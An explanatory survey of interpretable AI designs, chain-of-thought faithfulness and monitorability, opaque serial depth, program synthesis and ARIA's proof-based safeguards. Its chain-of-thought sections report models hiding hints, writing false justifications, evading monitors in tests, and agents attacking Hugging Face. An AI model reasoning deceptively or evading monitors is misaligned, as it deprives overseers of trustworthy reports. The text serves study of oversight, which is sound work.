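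Outsiders can check these scores more easily than the claims about interpretability, by running the released model on the same benchmarks. Until someone does, the only scores are the developer's. They suggest that this design loses far less capability than weight sparsity does, but it also makes a far smaller part of the model readable.

### Transformers that convert into programs

Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen went much further in 2023. They trained small transformers that can then be rewritten as Python code. Each token starts with a few variables, such as its identity and its position, and every variable takes one of a fixed set of values. Each layer reads some of these variables and writes its result to a new variable, rather than blending them into one vector.

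An attention head in this design follows a rule that gives, for each value of one variable, a single value of another to look for. To reverse a list of four letters, for example, position 1 could attend to position 4, position 2 to position 3, and so on, with the head copying the letter it finds. An MLP becomes a lookup table. During training, the model holds probabilities over possible rules, which gradually sharpen until each head can be fixed to one rule. The Python program then does exactly what the network does.

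A person can read every line of the resulting program and run it in a debugger, though the purpose of a rule may still take some effort to work out. The developers trained such models on seven small algorithmic tasks, including reversing, sorting and checking brackets, mostly with inputs of up to eight symbols. The programs were over 99% accurate on five of the tasks, but only about 76% accurate on the hardest, which was ranking symbols by how often they occur. For text classification and finding names in sentences, the developers reported that the programs performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size.

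These programs are difficult to scale up. A lookup table that reads two variables with 8 values each has 64 entries, but with 10,000 values each it would have 100 million, so a program for real text has to sort words into a small number of categories first. Choosing among fixed rules is also harder to train than adjusting continuous weights, and the programs fell behind ordinary transformers when the team lengthened the inputs. A program for a language task can also fill many pages with tables, more than a person can keep in mind.

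### Experts with a single meaning

Some designers have used the routing in mixture-of-experts models for readability as well as speed. If a model has enough small experts, each can specialise in one subject, and there is less need to represent several meanings in one unit.

Monet, which Jungwoo Park and colleagues published in 2024, has 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing that many separately would take far too much memory, so the model assembles each expert from two halves. 512 first halves and 512 second halves give 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations, but memory grows only with the number of halves. The team trained models of up to 4.1 billion parameters and reported benchmark scores close to those of dense models of the same size. They also found experts devoted to particular subjects or programming languages, and could switch off the experts for one subject with little harm to the model's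 performance on others.

Sharing halves limits how separate the experts can be. Each first half belongs to 512 experts, so changing it to alter one expert would also alter the other 511.

In 2025 Xingyi Yang and colleagues introduced MoE-X, which sends each token to the experts that would respond with the fewest active neurons. They reasoned that a sparse response is more likely to have one clear meaning. They first tested it on chess, where the position of every piece is known, so researchers can check whether a neuron tracks a particular fact about the board without relying on human judgement. On English text, its neurons were easier to describe than the features of sparse autoencoders, and it predicted words slightly better than GPT-2, a 2019 model that is now a weak baseline.

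In both designs, a person can tell what a unit responds to, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. The attention layers, the connections between experts, and the router's choice of one expert over another remain as opaque as before. The labels people give the units are also open to the same interpretability illusion as the names of sparse autoencoder features.

### Training that always reaches the same model

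The mathematician Joseph Van Name has proposed restricting training instead of the finished model. Ordinary training starts from random weights, and two runs with different starting points end in different networks. Van Name wants pseudodeterministic training, in which different random starts lead to the same model. Recording the seed lets someone repeat one run, but the model still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed.

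Simple models can already have the property. A linear regression with a suitable penalty has a single best set of weights, and any sound training method will find it from any starting point. Neural networks don't have the property, partly because their neurons can be reordered. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function, so a layer of ten neurons has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent arrangements. A useful definition of the property has to ignore such reorderings. Separate training runs also tend to find solutions that differ by more than reordering.

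Such a model is attractive for interpretability because an explanation of it would not depend on chance. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points differ in many of the features they find. A method that always found the same features would avoid this problem.

Pseudodeterministic training would not make a network's features readable. A regression with 10,000 inputs can have a unique best solution that is still too large for anyone to understand. Uniqueness is also separate from deterministic inference, so a pseudodeterministically trained network could still give different answers to the same input on a busy server.

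Van Name reports that he has trained pseudodeterministic multi-layer classifiers, word embeddings (vectors representing word meanings) and models that measure the security of block ciphers such as AES, a standard encryption method. He gives no comparison with ordinary networks that could be used to estimate any loss in accuracy. He says he has not managed to train pseudodeterministic transformers or convolutional networks, the usual design for images. One obstacle is that large models learn from small random batches of data. Van Name thinks training might have to use all the data for every update, which would be impractical for a language model trained on trillions of tokens. He expects that AI would have to be rebuilt from scratch and is not sure all of it would work. For now, he suggests using the method for narrow tasks or for the first few layers of a larger network.

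### Scale and measured loss

"Developers" in the last column means that the people who built the model also measured the loss.

| Design | Largest scale shown | Measured loss | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs (CoGA²M) | 300 tabular datasets | Top third of about 30 methods | Developers (Dimitriadis and colleagues) |
| Additive models in general | Published comparisons on real tabular data | No consistent loss against neural networks; some with larger data | Reviewers (Doohan and colleagues) |
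| Rule list (CORELS) | Arrest records from one county | None visible against COMPAS | Developers |
| Concept bottleneck for images | 200 bird species | About 2.5 points; none on knee X-rays | Developers |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Within about 10% of models with 2–16 times the compute | Developers (Guide Labs) |
| Transformer programs | Short algorithmic tasks and small text tasks | On a par at small scale; larger with longer inputs | Developers |
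| Monet | 4.1 billion parameters | Small against dense models of equal size | Developers |
| MoE-X | About the size of GPT-2 | None against GPT-2 | Developers |
| Pseudodeterministic training | Multi-layer classifiers and word embeddings | No figure | – |

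## Using readable reasoning or a readable program instead of a readable network

A builder can also leave the network opaque and have a language model write something people can read, either its reasoning before it answers or a program that people check and then run without the model. A model can write out reasoning for almost any task, but readers can't be sure that this reasoning is what drove the answer. With a program, they can see exactly how it reaches its answer, though many tasks are too vague or too varied for anyone to program.

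### When the text has to carry the computation

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, a series of written steps that they read back as input. Sometimes the answer doesn't depend on these steps. For example, a model can work out 7 + 5 in one forward pass, so any steps it writes beforehand may have no effect.

Harder problems can force a model to use its written reasoning. Within a pass, each layer can use results only from the layers below it, and a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. A model with 40 layers can therefore do at most 40 layers of computation in sequence before it has to write a token.

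Some problems need fewer successive steps than they seem to. Suppose a prompt lists every employee's manager and asks who is eight levels above Ann. A person would look up eight names in turn. A network could instead do it in three rounds, by finding everyone's manager's manager at once, combining those results to get four levels up, and combining again to get eight.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore measure the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Each gate in the circuit takes at most two numbers, and the depth is the longest path from input to output. Adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of at most 9:

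- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies a ReLU, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that avoids anything a person can read, such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the calculated upper bounds are 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high because most of its extra computation happens in parallel.

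Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions, such as a standard form of planning, have no shallow circuits. A transformer can't solve large cases of such a problem in a single pass, so it has to write intermediate results. Those results need not be understandable to people. Models mostly write readable steps because they first learned to imitate human text, and later training can weaken that habit.

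### Testing whether the text reveals the cause

The most common test plants a hint. In the version by Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favours another option, which they choose at random. If the model switches to that option, a second language model judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The score is

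$$\frac{\text{answers that switched and acknowledged the hint}}{\text{answers that switched}}$$

If the hint changes 20 answers and the text acknowledges it in 8 of them, the score is 40%. Searching for the word "professor" would be less accurate, because a model may mention the hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in its reasoning.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in an Anthropic study from April 2025, when models used hints to reach their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

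Text that gets a low score may still have affected the model's answer. Suppose a hint in favour of refusal leads a model to list only a loan applicant's weaknesses, and the model then refuses because of that list. The list omits the hint, so it doesn't reveal why the applicant's strengths are missing. Exame reports that for some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that had failed Zaman and Srivastava's hint test. An auditor looking for improper influence should still care about the missing hint.

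Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake, the model probably didn't depend on that step. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the exact wording may have carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. These comparisons are much easier to interpret with reproducible logits and recorded seeds, since the answer might otherwise change even when the reasoning doesn't.

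Some models appear to settle on an answer early but keep writing out their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study that detected this from the models' activations and called it "Reasoning Theater". *Lie to Me*, however, cites a comparison in which the written reasoning of three reasoning models was substantially more faithful than that of ordinary models, though the comparison used only one type of hint on one benchmark.

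Researchers call reasoning text monitorable if it helps someone catch bad behaviour, which is what matters in practice for safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitorability as a promising but fragile opportunity that development choices could destroy. According to the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, cited in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026), investigators have already relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

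Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help, however. Exame reports that in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a monitoring model missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Perhaps the reasoning made the violations look justified, but OpenAI's documentation gives neither a cause nor the number of cases. Both models came from OpenAI, so they may also have shared blind spots. In other published experiments, reading the reasoning helped.

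OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a later version was better at evading monitoring in some tests.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures to look for causes: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over the text. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The measures are imperfect, because models with more control over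 their text were not always better at evading monitors, according to Inc. Russia's account of the study.

### What readable reasoning costs

Each token a model writes takes another forward pass, and the passes must run one after another. A small model that writes at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that the small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation.

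A small model that writes out long reasoning can need more computation than a larger model that writes less. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so an 80-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000 tokens needs about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 20,000 tokens needs about $3.2 \times 10^{14}$, or twice as many. The smaller model also takes 20 times as many successive steps, so the user may wait longer even though each step is faster.

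Developers who want readable reasoning also have to give up some kinds of training. A penalty on length reduces the compute each answer needs, but it can compress the reasoning until it is little use for monitoring. A penalty on suspicious reasoning may train a model to hide its intentions instead of changing them. OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* finds this mostly convincing, and says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

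Training may also be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought $C$ for being informative about the model's output $Y$, given the prompt $X$. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

$$I(C;Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid X, C)}{p(Y \mid X)}\right]$$

If "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone reads the reasoning, and the reasoning settles the answer, then the reasoning carries one bit of information about the answer. The method needs no monitor during training, so training can't teach the model to fool one. Monitorability improved in all three models that the team had deliberately made harder to monitor. But informative reasoning can still be false. The lender's explanation, which cites income, would score well even if the postcode drove the decision.

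### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some designs avoid the limits of written tokens by passing vectors from one reasoning step to the next. Coconut, a 2024 design, feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input without choosing a token. The potential gain is large because a token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits. Training can also adjust a vector slightly to make it more useful to the next step, which it can't do with a chosen token.

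That flexibility also makes the steps hard to read, because nothing ties a vector to a meaning that people share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that researchers might still translate such vectors into words with a logit lens, which applies the model's usual last step to an intermediate vector. Without a reliable translation, every hidden step adds a full pass through the model to the unreadable computation. By their bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model, 1,000 hidden steps would increase the opaque depth from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

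In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width of the vectors and $T$ the number of tokens or hidden steps. The growth rates leave out constant factors.

| Design | What carries the reasoning forward | Growth of opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Written tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state passed from token to token | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Hidden chain of thought | A vector fed back to the first layer | about $T \times L(\log T + \log D)$ |
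| Looped transformer with a fixed number of loops | Written tokens, with more layers of work between them | As for an ordinary transformer with more layers |

A looped transformer runs one block of layers several times before it produces each token. If a 40-layer model runs ten of its layers four times, each token passes through 70 layers, but the model stores weights for only 40. Kahn reports that looped models have matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation, but names no studies. Repeating a block saves memory but not computation, so the reported saving would have to come from elsewhere, such as shorter written reasoning.

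After reports that GPT-6 Astra used this technique, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). If so, Astra still has to write down the steps of long computations. Critics told Kahn that they worried more about the precedent, because competitors might use much more looping. OpenAI also found that better base models reason better without text, which suggests that models can achieve more per pass without added depth.

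Estimates of a model's opaque depth can depend heavily on whether its intermediate steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma writes by repeatedly revising a block of text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that an upper bound on its opaque depth was 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't read the intermediate versions, and 1.1 times if they can.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting a step as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there, and developers haven't since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the output as another kind of data. Coconut fails because its vectors are a new kind of output. By this measure, opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation without a readable step, has grown slowly in standard transformers.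 Developers can apply the rule before training, so they could avoid an opaque design early. However, the rule deliberately ignores ordinary reinforcement learning, so a model can pass even if its reasoning has become gibberish.

### Letting a model write the program

If the task is precise enough, the model doesn't have to be present when the decision happens. It can write a program, and the operator can run only that. Take a rule for sorting loan applications by score:

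```python
def sort(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        i = 0
        while i < len(result) and result[i] <= x:
            i += 1
        result.insert(i, x)
    return result
```

A reader can prove that this works on lists of any length. If `result` is in order before the program handles `x`, it is still in order afterward, because the program inserts `x` just before the first item greater than it. Everything before `x` is then at most `x`, and everything after it is greater. `result` starts empty, which counts as ordered, so it is in order at the end. Tests alone can't establish this, since even ten different scores have 3,628,800 possible orders.

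The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, the statement of what it must do. Requiring the output to be in order isn't enough, because a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even then, it doesn't determine the order of applicants with equal scores. This program keeps them in order of arrival, but replacing `<=` with `<` would reverse them. Both versions meet the specification, and the difference could decide who gets the last available loan.

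The bank's three loan rules can also be written as a short program that refuses if `missed >= 2`, approves if `4 * loan < income`, and otherwise refuses. A reviewer can notice if the model wrote `> 2` by mistake. The reviewer can also see that the program never reads the applicant's postcode, which nobody could confirm by inspecting an opaque network. Income might still act as a proxy for postcode, but the reviewer knows which inputs to investigate.

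With amounts in whole dollars, the program has no rounding and gives the same answer on every machine. It also runs on a cheap processor. Once the reviewers have approved the code, it doesn't matter if the model that wrote it used random sampling on a busy server.

The main loss is that these rules accept fewer kinds of input. They can't take account of a letter explaining that an applicant missed payments while in hospital. The bank could use a language model to turn the letter into form entries, such as "in hospital, March to May", and then apply the rules to them. People could check the entries, but the step that turns the letter into entries would be opaque again.

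### Programs extracted from networks or found by search

Some systems start from a trained network and look for a program that does the same job. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a network. It runs the tree, records what the network would have done in each situation that arises, and retrains the tree on those actions. On the video game Pong, the tree matched the network's perfect score when the inputs were the positions of the objects.

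In another 2018 study, Abhinav Verma and colleagues searched for short driving programs that imitated a network in a car-racing simulator. The programs were slower than the network but drove more smoothly. They could also finish some unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed, so restricting the driver to a short program seems to have improved reliability.

MIPS, by Eric Michaud and colleagues (2024), turns a small recurrent network into a Python program. It simplifies the network until its internal states behave like bits or whole numbers, then searches for formulas that connect them. It solved 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks that such networks can learn. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write the programs directly, but failed 13 that MIPS solved.

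A language model can also write a readable program directly, without a trained network to copy. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses a language model to write many versions of a function, runs and scores them, and puts the best ones in the model's next prompt. It found a 512-point solution to a geometric puzzle in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, wrote a short scheduling rule that Google says recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. Google also says the rule performed better than a deep-learning alternative and was easier to understand and debug.

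A program can match or beat a network when it has a few meaningful inputs and a computer can score the result. None of these systems has replaced a network at translating text or recognising faces, where people can judge a result but nobody has written down the rule.

### Proofs that people don't have to read

Longer programs need automatic checking. A model can supply a proof along with its code, and a small program called a proof checker can confirm every step. If the checker is correct, it doesn't matter whether the model is trustworthy or how long it searched. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, just as multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than finding the factors of 8,051.

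The same idea can apply to a network that nobody can read. Suppose a network controls a heater and $e$ is the difference between the actual and desired temperatures. If a checker can prove that

$$|e_{\text{next}}| \le 0.9\,|e|$$

for every permitted temperature, the error must fall below a tenth of its initial size within 22 steps. The short inequality is a certificate. It proves one useful fact about the controller without explaining how the controller works.

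A checked proof may be unreadable. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) relays a claim that Claude helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and that Anthropic then cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even the shorter version would fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines a page. If the claim holds up, mathematicians could trust the result long before they understood the proof. People still have to read the theorem to check that it is the statement they wanted proved.

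### ARIA's plan and its change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a programme around this idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits. AI would help experts build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as a power grid, and define what counts as harm. The AI would then search for a proof that the chance of harm stayed below a set threshold. Dalrymple argued that ordinary tests can't give such a guarantee, because they cover only a finite number of prompts.

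In November 2025, ARIA abandoned its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann adds in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million set aside for that team went to tools for writing and checking proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

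Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a formally verified firewall. An earlier programme, HACMS, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on systems that included a helicopter. Proofs have been too laborious for most software. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel later used in HACMS, they needed about 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of C code. Ammann expects AI to reduce this work, which would make the approach much less laborious, but people would still have to check the specifications.

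### Where specifications run out

The most common objection to ARIA's original plan is that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The move towards software fits that objection, although ARIA's stated reasons for the change don't include a failure to specify safety. A firewall's inputs are bits, and engineers can define exactly which packets it should block. "Don't harm the patient" and "write a fair summary" have no such definition. People often use neural networks because they can't write the rule themselves, such as one that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

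Specifications also depend on a model of the world. The heater's certificate applies to the real room only if the equations describe that room accurately. If they leave out an open window, the room stays cold even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple planned to address this with models that describe uncertainty explicitly, tools that let experts refine them, and human audits. Ammann adds a backup controller and monitors that check whether observations still fit the model. If the room cooled too fast, a monitor could switch control to a simple thermostat. This approach suits heaters and perhaps power grids, where engineers already have useful equations. It is much weaker for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what people do after reading its answers.

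Even with a perfect model, people would still have to decide which risks are acceptable. A proof might show that a lending program refuses at most 2% of applicants who would have repaid, but not whether 2% is low enough or who should bear those mistakes. Ammann treats this as a problem for the social sciences and is looking for ways for the people affected to deliberate and bargain over such limits.
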